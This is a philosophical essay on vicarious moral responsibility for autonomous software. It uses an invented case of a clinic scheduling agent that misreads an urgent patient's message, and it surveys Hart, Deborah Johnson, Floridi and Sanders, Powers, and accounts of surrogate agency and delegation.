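# Vicarious moral responsibility for autonomous computer systems

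## Responsibility and autonomous systems: the terms and a running case

Vicarious moral responsibility is moral responsibility, in some sense, for what another person or thing did. Parents, for example, answer for small children, and employers answer for staff. Philosophers and lawyers now ask whether people can also bear it for autonomous systems, meaning software or machines that select their actions without a person approving each one. The question is hard when such a system hurts someone and the person who put it to work neither intended nor predicted the harm.

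### The clinic case

The manager of a small eye clinic buys a scheduling agent from a software vendor. The agent reads patients' messages, moves appointments and writes back with the new times. When a patient accepts a new slot, or a slot stays empty, the agent changes the weight it gives to similar moves, so after some months it behaves somewhat differently from when the vendor installed it. A receptionist has a screen that lists every move as it happens and a button that switches the agent off, but the agent does not wait for the receptionist's approval before making a move.

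One Monday a patient who has an urgent appointment on Thursday writes that she can't wait until Thursday if her sight gets any worse. The agent processes the message as notice that she can't come on Thursday. It gives her slot to someone else and books her in nineteen days later. The move appears on the screen among about sixty others that morning, and the receptionist misses it. The patient assumes that a doctor has read her message and decided she can wait. By the time a doctor examines her, she has lost much of the sight in one eye, which she would have kept if she had been treated that Thursday.

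The vendor is the developer, the party that builds the system. The manager is the deployer, who puts it to work for his own purposes (fewer empty slots and fewer phone calls). The receptionist is the user, who works with the system or acts on its output. The patient is none of these, and may not have known that the clinic had such a system. Nobody wanted her to be harmed, and nobody predicted this particular misreading. The case does not yet specify how well the vendor tested the agent or what warnings the manager had, though both may matter a good deal.

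*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that an organisation that deploys a system chooses whether to use it, how much authority to give it, what evidence to keep and which risks to accept. The clinic's manager made all of these decisions when he bought the agent and turned it on, perhaps without realising it.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Several people could give different answers about who was responsible for the patient's injury and all be right, because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four of them in a 1967 essay. His example, which Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces, is a sea captain who gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses his ship. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his job (role responsibility),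 and he was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it (causal responsibility). Doctors considered him responsible for his actions because he was sane (capacity responsibility), and the courts held him responsible, so he faced legal consequences (liability responsibility).

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. Storms and software can both have it, so calling the scheduling agent a cause of the injury has no controversial implications. But the injury has other causes too. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) suggest a test from legal theory on which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The manager's purchase, the vendor's way of building the agent, and even the patient's choice of words all pass this test. Porter and colleagues therefore treat causation as necessary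 but never sufficient for moral responsibility.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that attach to a position. The manager has a duty to see that urgent patients get urgent appointments, whatever system he uses to book them. The receptionist may have a duty to watch the screen, but an assigned duty can be badly designed. Porter and colleagues hold that a role responsibility should be clear, suited to its context, achievable in practice and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Checking sixty moves in a morning while answering the phone looks doubtful on the last two counts. They also warn of what writers on automation call the "moral crumple zone", where the person nearest to an accident takes the blame for the failure of a whole system. In the clinic that person is the receptionist. The agent has tasks but, on their view, no moral or legal duties.

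Liability responsibility concerns who must pay compensation or face punishment under the law. It is a poor guide to moral responsibility, because the law sometimes makes people pay whether or not they did anything wrong. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) gives strict liability and vicarious liability as the standard cases. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault, and vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, pay for a wrong that another committed. A court might order the clinic to compensate the patient without settling whether the manager had behaved badly.

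Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand what conduct is required, reason about it, and act accordingly. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds this idea at the core of Hart's work and traces it to Aristotle. On this view, people are responsible for their actions because they can understand the relevant considerations and direct their own behaviour. The manager and the receptionist have this capacity. Most philosophers deny that present computer systems have it in the form that moral responsibility requires.

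Outside philosophy, at least some people mix these senses. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment in which mock jurors divided fault in percentages. They put some of the fault on the AI system itself in 37.1% of the usable responses to a story about lost data, 39.6% for one about a leaked manuscript, and only 9.5% for one about a weight-loss plan. One participant assigned the system 35% of the fault for deleting files, but added that it could delete them only if the deployer's settings allowed it. This participant seems to have been rating causal responsibility. But other participants treated the system as having some independence from its deployer, so loose wording does not fully explain the result.

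### Blame and answerability

Hart does not list blame as a separate sense of responsibility. To be blameworthy is to deserve resentment, reproach or sanction for something, and Johnson explains it in her entry by combining the other senses. A person is typically blameworthy if they had the capacity to understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused a harm. Her example is a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door and so lets a burglar in. The clinic's manager has the capacity, and his purchase was among the causes, so his blameworthiness depends on whether he did something he was not supposed to do. He is much like the guard if he ignored a warning that the agent had trouble with sentences containing "if". But if he tested it carefully and had decent grounds for trusting it, it is hard to say what he did wrong.

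Even if the manager did nothing wrong, the patient can still ask him why he let a machine decide when she would see a doctor, and the question seems proper. Someone is answerable for something when others can properly ask them to explain it, justify it or make amends for it, whether or not they are blameworthy. The legal philosopher John Gardner treats explaining as fundamental. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008), he defines responsibility in its basic sense as the ability to give an account of oneself as a rational being, by offering a justification or an excuse. He takes from J. R. Lucas the complaint that the usual theories, including Hart's, are too preoccupied with blame. On Gardner's account, people who offer an excuse assert their responsibility rather than deny it, since they accept that the question was theirs to answer. The manager would be giving an answer, good or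 bad, if he replied that the agent had handled thousands of messages without a serious mistake, but not if he said only that the computer did it.

Gardner imagines a man who is struck and, in falling, knocks over a bystander. The man is no more answerable for that than a falling fridge would be, unless something he might have done, such as shouting a warning, would have spared the bystander. Gardner does not require that the man was able to do it. If that test carries over to the clinic, the manager and the receptionist both meet it easily. The patient would not have lost their sight if the manager had set a rule that sent any message about symptoms to a person, or if the receptionist had glanced at the right line of the screen.

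The fact that someone can properly be asked to explain damage does not show that they must also repair it. Explaining may take the manager an uncomfortable quarter of an hour, while compensation for a damaged eye could cost the clinic a great deal. A defender of vicarious responsibility therefore has to argue separately for the duty to make amends.

The word "accountability" needs care because writers use it in different senses. Porter and colleagues use it to mean deserving resentment and the blaming that goes with it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work is summarised in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, uses it to mean something much closer to answerability and wants to keep it separate from liability to compensate. Two writers can therefore agree that a deployer is accountable but disagree about most of what that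 implies.

### Two meanings of "autonomy"

The scheduling agent is autonomous in the engineer's sense. Its course of action takes shape only while it runs, in response to conditions around it and without human intervention. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, explain this sense with a program that buys shares in the best available company. When two companies tie, one version of the program stops and asks its owner to choose, while another breaks the tie on its own, say by taking the older company. The second version is more autonomous. They add that running without human help is not sufficient, since a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers does that too, even though its programmer fixed every step in advance.

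Moral philosophers usually mean something else by "autonomous". The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a sense in which people are autonomous when they act on their own authentic thoughts and motivations and can control what they do. Kant's stricter version requires a moral agent to determine the principles of its own action. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the contrast as one between weak autonomy, which is choosing the means to goals that someone else has supplied, and strong autonomy, which includes setting one's own goals and values. The clinic's agent picks which appointment to move but does not decide whether a full diary is worth having. Calling it autonomous in the weak sense implies nothing about free will, and a manager who says "it was autonomous,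 so it was the agent's decision" has confused the two senses.

Engineering autonomy is also something that people choose. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They grade it by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An observer can only read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch. The clinic's receptionist is an observer. The vendor could have made the receptionist an approver by having the same agent, with the same abilities, hold every change to an urgent appointment until the receptionist agreed, but someone decided against that design or didn't think of it.

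This counts against treating autonomy as an excuse, but it doesn't settle the question. Johnson and Verdicchio observe that people pay less attention to a machine once it can run without them, and that people who haven't watched it don't know what input it received and so can't easily predict what it will do. The manager got the agent he wanted, one he could stop thinking about, but he lost the kind of oversight and knowledge that responsibility ordinarily requires.

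### Three conditions and a question

Philosophers commonly place three conditions on moral responsibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them in much this form. The agency condition is that the person could choose freely how to act. The control condition is that a person is responsible only for what was in some sense under their control. The foreseeability (or epistemic) condition is that the person knew, or should have known, that the outcome could follow.

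The manager easily meets the first condition. Whether he meets the other two depends largely on how we describe what happened. He played no part in moving this appointment, but he could have limited what the agent was allowed to move. He did not foresee that it would misread this particular sentence, though he had reason to expect that software sometimes misunderstands a message. Some philosophers think that cases like his can leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

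Deborah Johnson has resisted that conclusion for much of her career. Her *Computer Ethics* (1985) was the first significant textbook in the field, and university courses soon adopted it widely. From 2001 until she retired in 2016, she taught at the University of Virginia in a department that studies engineering and society, and much of her work concerns the duties of engineers. When colleagues debated whether computers called for a new ethics, she argued that computers raise new versions of familiar moral problems, which people should address by extending the norms they already have. In *Computer systems* (2006), she applies this view to agency, arguing that a computer system is part of the moral world but is not a moral agent.

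If she is right, the patient can turn only to people, and the manager is the obvious first choice. He chose the agent, it worked for his clinic, and he benefited whenever it made no mistakes. But he meant no harm and may have taken every sensible precaution. Does he owe the patient an explanation, an apology, money, a promise to change how the clinic books its patients, or nothing at all? If he does owe something, is it because of something he did, or because of what the agent did on his behalf?

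## Agency: Johnson's argument that software is part of human action

*Computer systems* argues that a computer system has moral character even though it is not a moral agent. Johnson calls it a "moral entity" because people make it to behave in certain ways, and how they make it affects what others can do and what happens to them. She was answering writers who thought that computers were or could become moral agents, and others who thought that computers were mere machines and that morality applied only to the people who used them. Both groups assumed that only moral agents have moral character. If she is right, the clinic's patient can't blame the scheduling agent for her lost sight, but the vendor and the manager can't treat its mistake as a natural event for which no one is responsible.

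### Five conditions for action

Johnson takes her test for agency from the philosophy of action, in a version she had worked out with the philosopher Thomas Powers. Behaviour counts as action, and so becomes open to moral evaluation, only if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an "intending to act".
2. There is an outward, embodied event: the agent does something, typically by moving its body.
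3. The internal states cause the outward event, which is rationally directed at some state of the world.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on a "moral patient", a being that others can harm or help.

She grants computers the last four with little argument. When the scheduling agent moves an appointment, the computer's internal states change and cause a new entry in the diary. The effect of that entry is that a woman waits nineteen days for an examination, and this harms her. Someone might object that everything in a computer is physical, so "internal" and "outward" mean very little. Johnson replies that brains and arms are both physical too, and we still tell them apart.

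Johnson argues that computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states. Even if we described some of their states as mental, none would be an intending to act, because an intending to act comes from freedom. Suppose John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both think she is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack does not. Only John formed an intending to act, and Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. She takes it to be non-deterministic and thinks morality makes sense only because people have it.

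Some computers may also be non-deterministic, and defenders of machine agency had offered neural networks as examples. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether a computer's non-determinism resembles ours in the way that matters. This answer is too weak to support her conclusion that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. If nobody can know, the natural conclusion is that we can't tell whether computers are free.

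### The intentionality of artefacts

In philosophy, "intentionality" means being about something or directed at it, as a belief can be about the weather. Johnson distinguishes this from intending to do something. She says that computers have no intendings but do have intentionality, because their designers have set them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. She thinks of this as a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Her example is a search engine, whose programmer built the procedure that turns typed words into results without having to specify the results for every possible search.

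A stick also responds to input, since swinging it at a rock produces a collision. But nobody designed the stick to do this, so Johnson says it has a function of sorts but no intentionality. Intentionality in her sense therefore depends on where a thing's dispositions came from, so two objects could behave identically and differ in intentionality because somebody designed only one of them.

Johnson argues that a triad of intentionality is at work when a person acts with an artefact. The designer had intentions in making the artefact, the artefact is poised to behave in a certain way, and the user has intentions in setting it going. Each also contributes what she calls efficacy, the power to bring something about. The artefact is like a prosthetic limb because the user could not do the same thing without it. By "user" she means whoever puts the artefact to work, so in the clinic both the manager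 and the receptionist are users. She does not say how to divide responsibility between them.

On Johnson's account, the manager moved the appointment by means of the software, with the vendor's help, so it is a mistake to ask whether the manager or the software moved it. Someone who posts a letter similarly delivers a message by means of the postal service. The comparison is imperfect because postal workers are themselves agents, and Johnson denies that the software is one.

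### The landmine and the worm program

Johnson's simpler example is a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle. Many years later, a child playing in the field steps on it and is killed. By then the designers and the soldiers are far away, nobody operates the mine, and it can't help exploding under the child's weight. Johnson resists describing the mine's behavior as autonomous and necessary, like a falling rock's, because people deliberately made it able to work without them and used that ability. Neither the designers nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off.

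Johnson's second example is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm, a piece of code that copies itself, in each one it finds. The program reports back to the person who launched it. It also learns from its attempts which technique works best against which kind of machine, so eventually neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how it works. Johnson argues that this does not change their relation to what the program does, because "even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn." She sees the program as part of an action that the designer and user perform with it.

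The designer and user might say that they couldn't have known what the program would do. Johnson thinks this only shows that they were "engaging in risky behavior", since they started something whose consequences they could not foresee. Likewise, the clinic's manager can't excuse himself just by pointing out that a learning system is hard to predict, because he could have known that before he turned it on.

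The two examples make this argument look stronger than it is. Mines and worm programs are designed to do damage, so the people who release them are probably doing something wrong before anything unexpected happens. The scheduling agent is designed to fill empty slots. Driving is risky too, but we do not blame every careful driver who has an accident. To blame the manager, we would need to know whether the risk was reasonable, and Johnson offers no standard for this beyond telling designers and users to be careful. Her conclusion also seems to conflict with the traditional view as she summarizes it, which says that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee. Perhaps she would say that the manager could foresee some misreading, though not this one.

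The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a real case that tests the point better than her invented worm. A programmer released a worm on the internet as an experiment when such programs were relatively new, and it copied itself much faster than he had expected. We would not accept his surprise as an excuse today, because everyone in computing knows about worms. Whether he was negligent at the time may depend on what people in the field had already learned. If so, the manager of the first clinic to install a scheduling agent has a better excuse than the manager of the thousandth.

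### Accountability without mental states

Two years before Johnson's paper, Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* a kind of moral agency that needs no mental states. They count something as an agent if it is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing state), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether a system qualifies depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of observable features we use to describe it. The clinic's agent plausibly qualifies if we describe it by the messages that come in and the appointments that go out. It no longer looks adaptable if we describe its code line by line, because the code follows fixed rules, including rules for adjusting the agent's weights.

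They judge such an agent morally by setting a threshold on what we can observe. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. A clinic could rule that no urgent patient may wait more than a week. The scheduling agent would have broken that rule by twelve days, and we could judge it without asking what it intended.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) quotes the distinction between moral accountability and moral responsibility on which this proposal rests. An agent is morally accountable for something if it is the source and the thing can be morally evaluated. To be morally responsible as well, the agent must have the right intentional states. Floridi and Sanders compare artificial agents to dogs, which we correct or punish without considering them responsible. We can modify or delete software that behaves badly. They think this frees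 us from always having to find a guilty human, when a system may be too complex for anyone to trace its behaviour back to one.

"Accountable" here means being the source of a harm, which is close to what Hart called causal responsibility. It means much less than answerable, because a dog can't explain itself, and neither can the scheduling agent in any way that would satisfy the patient. Floridi and Sanders could agree, since they deliberately separate accountability from moral responsibility. *Do others mind?* goes further and argues that it is philosophically unsound to require internal mental states for moral agency.

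Johnson accepts that we can describe a computer at many levels, but she says a level that leaves out the people who design and use it is irrelevant to whether it is a moral agent. She says an artefact on its own is an abstraction that we form by mentally removing it from the practices that give it a purpose. She also thinks attributing independent agency to computers is dangerous, because it hides the human choices behind them and encourages the idea that technology develops by its own logic.

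Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, argue that it is misleading to ask whether such systems really are moral agents. The technology is still taking shape, so people can still decide how to think of it, and Johnson and Miller want them to keep it connected to human beings and avoid the term "artificial moral agent". Johnson argued similarly in 2015 that human choices would determine whether a responsibility gap appears. The concern about vocabulary persists. IVADO (2026), a Canadian research consortium, observes that AI researchers often call systems agents without implying moral responsibility, while philosophers usually mean a member of a moral community. In public discussion, people slip from one use to the other.

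Deleting the clinic's scheduling agent would do nothing for the patient. People must decide to delete it and make amends. This is a good reason not to stop at accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense, but it does not show that their concept is incoherent. One could call the software accountable and still demand an explanation from the manager. Johnson's claim that people would then stop looking for the manager is a prediction about human behaviour, and some evidence supports it. The mock jurors who assigned part of the fault to an AI system had less left to assign to anyone else. Even if calling software accountable has this bad effect, the description could still be accurate.

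### Freedom without undetermined choice

Johnson's denial that computers are agents depends heavily on her view of freedom. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if earlier causes fully determine their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls freedom one of the most contested conditions for moral responsibility, and reports little consensus on which capacities allow people to act freely.

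A compatibilist would want to know more about John and Jack. Perhaps Jack is more afraid of prison, or more reluctant to kill. If so, the difference between them has an ordinary explanation. If nothing explains it, John's decision looks like chance, which seems a poor basis for blaming him. Many compatibilists instead take freedom to be the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. This ability is close to what Hart called capacity responsibility, and a fully determined being could have it.

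If compatibilism is true, Johnson can still deny that the clinic's agent is a moral agent, because it is set to keep the diary full and cannot assess whether a patient's sight matters more. But she no longer has grounds for saying that no computer could ever be a moral agent, because moral agency would then depend on what a given machine can do.

Johnson could replace the premise with one about where a system's capacities come from. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, argue that robots cannot have the autonomy that moral agency requires because their capacities result from engineering and programming. This argument does not depend on indeterminism. We might also doubt the autonomy of a woman whose values someone had secretly implanted, even if she reasoned sensibly from them.

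Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, develops a view of this kind. A moral agent must have intentional states, respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, but it need not be conscious. Gudmunsen thinks that artificial systems normally fail to qualify because they are not both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. Designed systems generally lack autonomy, though some kinds of design might allow it. The most promising route is to let artificial agents evolve.

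This view avoids Johnson's mystery about undetermined choice and suits her emphasis on designers. But parents and teachers shape people's values too, so its defenders must explain why engineering undermines autonomy when upbringing does not. The view also leaves open whether machines could be autonomous if their designers settled less in advance.

### A computer's own reasons

Powers, Johnson's former co-author, came to a different view. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013), he keeps the traditional theory of action, including the requirement that an agent's own intentional states cause its behaviour, but argues that computers could meet that requirement. He assumes that whatever made human beings moral agents is entirely physical, so he thinks there is no ability a computer must lack in principle.

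Powers distinguishes external from internal intentional states. A sentence, a map and a shovel whose handle fits the human hand all have the external kind, because their makers gave it to them. Johnson's intentionality of artefacts is also external. Internal intentional states belong to the agent and make up its reasons for acting. Suppose a computer represents where Jones is standing, represents that Jones is to be killed, and executes a command to use lethal force. Powers says we would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if these states caused Jones's death in the normal operation of the software, but not if an electrical surge had flipped some of its switches.

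One might object that the programmers put those states there. Powers answers with two examples from Herbert Simon, an early AI researcher. A self-navigating vehicle creates internal symbols for features of the landscape and steers by them, and a chess program represents the position on the board and chooses moves in order to win. Simon thought both had intentions of their own. Powers adds that we never observe another person's reasons directly either. A brain scan might explain a man's strange behaviour to a neuroscientist, but it would not reveal his reasons, which we learn from what he says and does.

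This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that a computer's reasons be visible in its circuits, but it does less to show that the reasons exist. Powers says he can think of no evidence that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it, but there may also be no good evidence that they are. He also argues that agency does not require consciousness, noting that a book has intentional content without being conscious. But a book's content is external by his own definition, so the example can't show that internal states are possible without consciousness.

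### Learning in present AI models

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), published the same year as Johnson's paper with Miller, asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for what it does. This is the hardest question for Johnson. Her statement that the worm program learns as it was programmed to learn implies that the answer is no.

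The sentence only partly fits a large language model. Developers program how the model learns by choosing the training text and a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the text well, and they usually train it further towards behaviour they want. But they don't write the rules it ends up following, and they often can't say what those rules are.

The first fact is enough to support Johnson's claim that people remain connected to what the machine does. Her claim that designers put the machine's intentionality into it is harder to defend. The mine's designers wanted it to explode under a person's weight, and that disposition killed the child. Whoever launched the worm program wanted it to break into computers and left only the techniques unspecified. If the clinic's agent runs on a language model, nobody gave it the disposition to treat "can't wait until Thursday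 if my sight gets worse" as a cancellation. That disposition was a by-product of training. Johnson can still hold the vendor responsible for using a method with unpredictable by-products, but that conclusion rests on her argument about risk, and her account of intentionality adds little to it.

Some recent authors defend her position more bluntly. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that the "intentions" of AI systems come from outside them, and that calling the systems agents diverts attention from the organisations that program, buy and deploy them. The paper attributes the systems' outcomes mainly to design decisions, "including random factors or errors". This makes the claim too easy to defend, because even an outcome that nobody decided on would count in its favour.

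There is now disagreement about whether present models have the mental states that Johnson's first condition requires. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide this into two questions, whether the models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that language models do well on the first by the standards of several leading theories of representation. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats whether AI systems have beliefs as a largely empirical question. It adds that if treating a system as an agent is useful, perhaps even indispensable, for explaining its behaviour, this is at least good evidence that it is one.

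*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more doubtful, for a reason close to Johnson's. On one theory, a model's words have intentionality because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. But the paper points out that the theory leaves open whether the model performs the mapping intentionally. A system could then have intentionality without intending anything, as Johnson said of the search engine. The call for papers for *AI Agents*, from the philosophy journal *Inquiry* (deadline May 2026), still lists it as an open question whether such systems can form intentions or act for reasons.

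The answer may matter less to the clinic's patient than Johnson feared, because employers can answer for staff who are full moral agents. Hudson, writing for Aalto University, reports on a paper in which the philosopher Frank Martela holds that agents built on language models have "functional free will". Martela also says that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct an AI how to behave, so his account still includes the developers. In earlier joint work, Johnson and Powers had suggested that some software acts on a client's behalf as a surrogate agent, without claiming that it was a genuine moral agent.

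## Software that acts on someone's behalf

When lawyers, stockbrokers and performers' managers are at work, they pursue what a client wants, within a role that has its own rules, and their personal interest lies in doing the job properly. They differ from the agent moral philosophers usually picture, who pursues their own desires and interests within moral limits on how far they may go at other people's expense. Johnson and Powers (2009), in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, call this kind of work surrogate agency and argue that it is a good model for the moral agency of computers. The model seems to avoid the question, raised by other writers, of whether computers have anything comparable to human intelligence, rationality or consciousness. A stockbroker can buy shares for a client without wanting them, so it may not matter that a program wants nothing.

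Johnson had argued in *Computer systems* that computers are not moral agents, so it is surprising that she describes their moral agency here. The two positions are compatible if she and Powers mean only that a program can fill a role like a lawyer's, which might not require the "intending to act" that she thinks computers lack. But a lawyer is already a moral agent in the ordinary sense before taking on a client, and it is unclear how much of the role a program could fill without being one too.

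### How a program resembles a stockbroker

A client who hires a surrogate wants a certain outcome, authorises a range of activities to achieve it, supplies information, and expects the surrogate to stay within certain limits. Johnson and Powers find the same elements when someone deploys a program. By "user" they mean the person who deployed it, so in the clinic the client is the manager, not the receptionist. He wants a full diary and few phone calls, and he authorised the agent to read messages, move appointments and write to patients. The agent works from the diary and patients' messages, and its limits are the settings he chose from those the vendor offered.

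On this model, the agent's client is the clinic, not the patient. She may have assumed that whoever answered her message was looking after her, but the agent was managing the clinic's diary. A human booking clerk would also work for the clinic, but most of us would expect the clerk to care what happened to her.

Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, uses share trading to illustrate the parallel between human agents and software. An investor once had to phone a stockbroker, who found a buyer or seller and made the trade. Now the investor can enter the order on a trading platform, and computers run the exchange. Some investors give a trading bot a few parameters and leave the rest to it. The purpose of the trade is the same, but no person specifies each step.

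This shows that software can do the same job as a human surrogate, but not that it has the same moral position. Tollon recalls Johnson and Miller's argument that doing the same task is not enough for moral agency. Scientists test a model of a physical system by how accurately it represents the system, but nobody tests a trading bot by how well it represents a stockbroker's thinking, only by how much money it makes within its limits. A traffic light and a traffic officer both direct cars, but we judge only the officer morally.

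### Information, diligence and authority

Surrogates need accurate information to act properly for someone. Human surrogates are often responsible for gathering it and keeping it up to date, but Johnson and Powers think that whether a computer agent has adequate information depends on its program and on the person it serves. A clerk who found the patient's message puzzling would have had a duty to phone her. The scheduling agent could have asked her only if the vendor had built it to do so and the manager had left that feature on. The duty to find out therefore passes to the vendor and the manager, even though they will never see the message.

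A lawyer can also speak for a client. *The Problem of the Faithless Principal*, an article on legal ethics, argues that lawyers exercise their clients' capacities for them, and that the critical one is the capacity to give reasons when someone demands them. The scheduling agent might produce a sentence about why it moved the appointment, but the patient also wants to know why the clinic left such decisions to software, and the manager would have to explain that.

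Human and computer agents differ most in what happens after a mistake. When a stockbroker's conduct falls below a certain standard of diligence or authority, the client can sue, and a court can hold the stockbroker liable. The manager can't sue the scheduling agent, which has no money to pay damages. Johnson and Powers suggest developing standards of diligence and authority for computer agents, perhaps before putting the agents into operation.

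Authority and diligence would have to be separate standards, since authority concerns what a surrogate may do at all and diligence concerns how carefully the surrogate does it. Even if the manager had forbidden the agent to move an urgent appointment unless the patient asked, the agent would have moved this one, because it mistook the patient's message for a cancellation. A standard of diligence might have saved her sight, for instance by requiring the agent to confirm with a patient before giving away an urgent slot. Even if she really had cancelled, a limit on the agent's authority could have stopped it from making an urgent patient wait nineteen days for a new appointment.

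The proposal has two weaknesses. First, standards for stockbrokers work partly because stockbrokers dislike being sued. The threat of a lawsuit can't deter a program, so a standard for computer agents has to bind the people who build, test and deploy them. Second, the right to sue that Johnson and Powers describe belongs to the client, but the person hurt in the clinic was not the client. A very full diary might satisfy a standard that measured only how well the agent served the manager.

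### Which acts are the client's to answer for

Johnson and Powers ask how far a surrogate may go for a client, and whether acting for a client absolves the surrogate of responsibility. The clinic case also raises the question of whether the client is responsible for what the surrogate does. According to *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, we rightly blame people for what others do on their behalf when they expressly or tacitly authorised those others to act. The manager expressly authorised the agent to move appointments. He didn't authorise it to misread messages, but nobody authorises mistakes, and if that were an excuse, clients would be responsible for very little.

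We therefore need to know how far an authorisation extends. Garcia-Godinez argues that this depends on the "proxy power" that the principal (the person represented) grants, since this power limits what the proxy can do in the principal's name. Garcia-Godinez also distinguishes responsibility for a proxy's act from vicarious responsibility for the wrongs of a servant, trustee or delegate. If that is right, it matters whether we compare the scheduling agent to a proxy or to a member of staff, and "surrogate" could mean either.

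Both authority and its limits can be unstated. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, someone who has to deliver a package across the country may do whatever a reasonable person would think necessary or incidental to the delivery, but may not buy a gaming system. Similarly, a human clerk whose job was to keep the diary full would understand that this did not include making an urgent patient wait nineteen days. A clerk who did so anyway would have exceeded their authority, and the manager could say with some justification that he had never asked for that.

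The manager can't say it so easily about software. An agent built on a language model may respect many limits that nobody spelled out, but unless someone had tested it on urgent patients, he was only hoping that it would respect this one. He could have written the limit into the settings, or asked the vendor whether that was possible. That failure was his own, and he would be responsible for it even if there were no such thing as vicarious responsibility.

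In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) explains why delegating should have moral consequences of its own. Porter borrows the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's contrast between cooking with tools and machines and having someone cook for you. Porter argues that people do delegate to an autonomous system because their instructions don't fully determine what it does, whereas they do determine what a washing machine does. When people delegate, they start the task, a proxy carries it out in their place, and the proxy has their authorisation. Starting something is not enough on its own, since someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. But when all three features are present, Porter argues, the consequences are as attributable to the people who delegated as if they had acted themselves.

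Porter uses "attributable" to mean that the principal is fairly open to moral appraisal for the consequences, which is close to being answerable for them. Whether the principal is also blameworthy depends on the decision to delegate. That decision may have been negligent, left out moral considerations such as whether the people put at risk would benefit, or served a purpose that didn't justify the risk. Filling the clinic's empty slots might justify some risk to waiting patients because it helps them, but reducing phone calls probably wouldn't.

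The phrase "as if the principal had acted personally" goes too far. If the manager had read the message himself and misunderstood it, we would criticise him for reading carelessly. Since he delegated the reading, we can criticise him only for how he chose, set up or supervised the agent. We can judge him for the same injury in both cases, but for different conduct, and he might have a good defence in only one of them.

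### When a surrogate exceeds its instructions

Philosophers disagree about how much responsibility a human surrogate can pass back to the client. Porter discusses Frances Kamm's case of a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant for a landlord, knowing the tenant will become homeless. Kamm holds only the landlord responsible for this. McMahan's *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency* examines that view and Kamm's further claim that who is responsible can affect whether the act is permissible. According to Porter, McMahan objects to the further claim, arguing that the landlord may have a right that nobody prevent the eviction but has no permission to do wrong that he could pass on to the lawyer, who could resign.

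Porter concludes that human proxies share responsibility in two situations: when they freely carry out a task they know to be wrong, and when they deliberately go outside their mandate, either in what they do or in how they do it. Neither situation applies to the scheduling agent, which did not know that anything was wrong and did not deliberately disobey anyone.

This makes the manager's position worse than that of an ordinary client. If a human clerk had deliberately ignored his instructions, he could have put much of the responsibility on the clerk. When software departs from what he wanted, he can put responsibility only on other people. The vendor has a lot to explain if the agent ignored a limit the manager set, but the manager must do most of the explaining if he never set one.

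Some writers would hold the manager responsible whatever the agent did. In Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), Johnson and Merel Noorman, a researcher in Amsterdam, hold that human beings are always responsible for what artificial agents do. They quote an earlier paper by Mamdani and Pitt, on which the owner "assumes responsibility for all possible behavior of an agent" while it acts as the owner's surrogate, even if the owner has not approved each action. This rule has the advantage that the patient would always know whom to ask, but it seems too strict if "responsibility" includes blame. Suppose the vendor had sent out a faulty update the night before, and the manager could not have known. The agent was still acting for him, so the patient could properly ask him for an explanation, but it would be unfair to resent him for the fault.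 If an intruder had taken control of the agent, it would arguably no longer have been his surrogate.

### Three conceptions of artificial agency

Johnson and Noorman returned to surrogate agency in 2014, distinguishing three things people may mean when they call an artefact an agent. Tollon describes and criticises their scheme.

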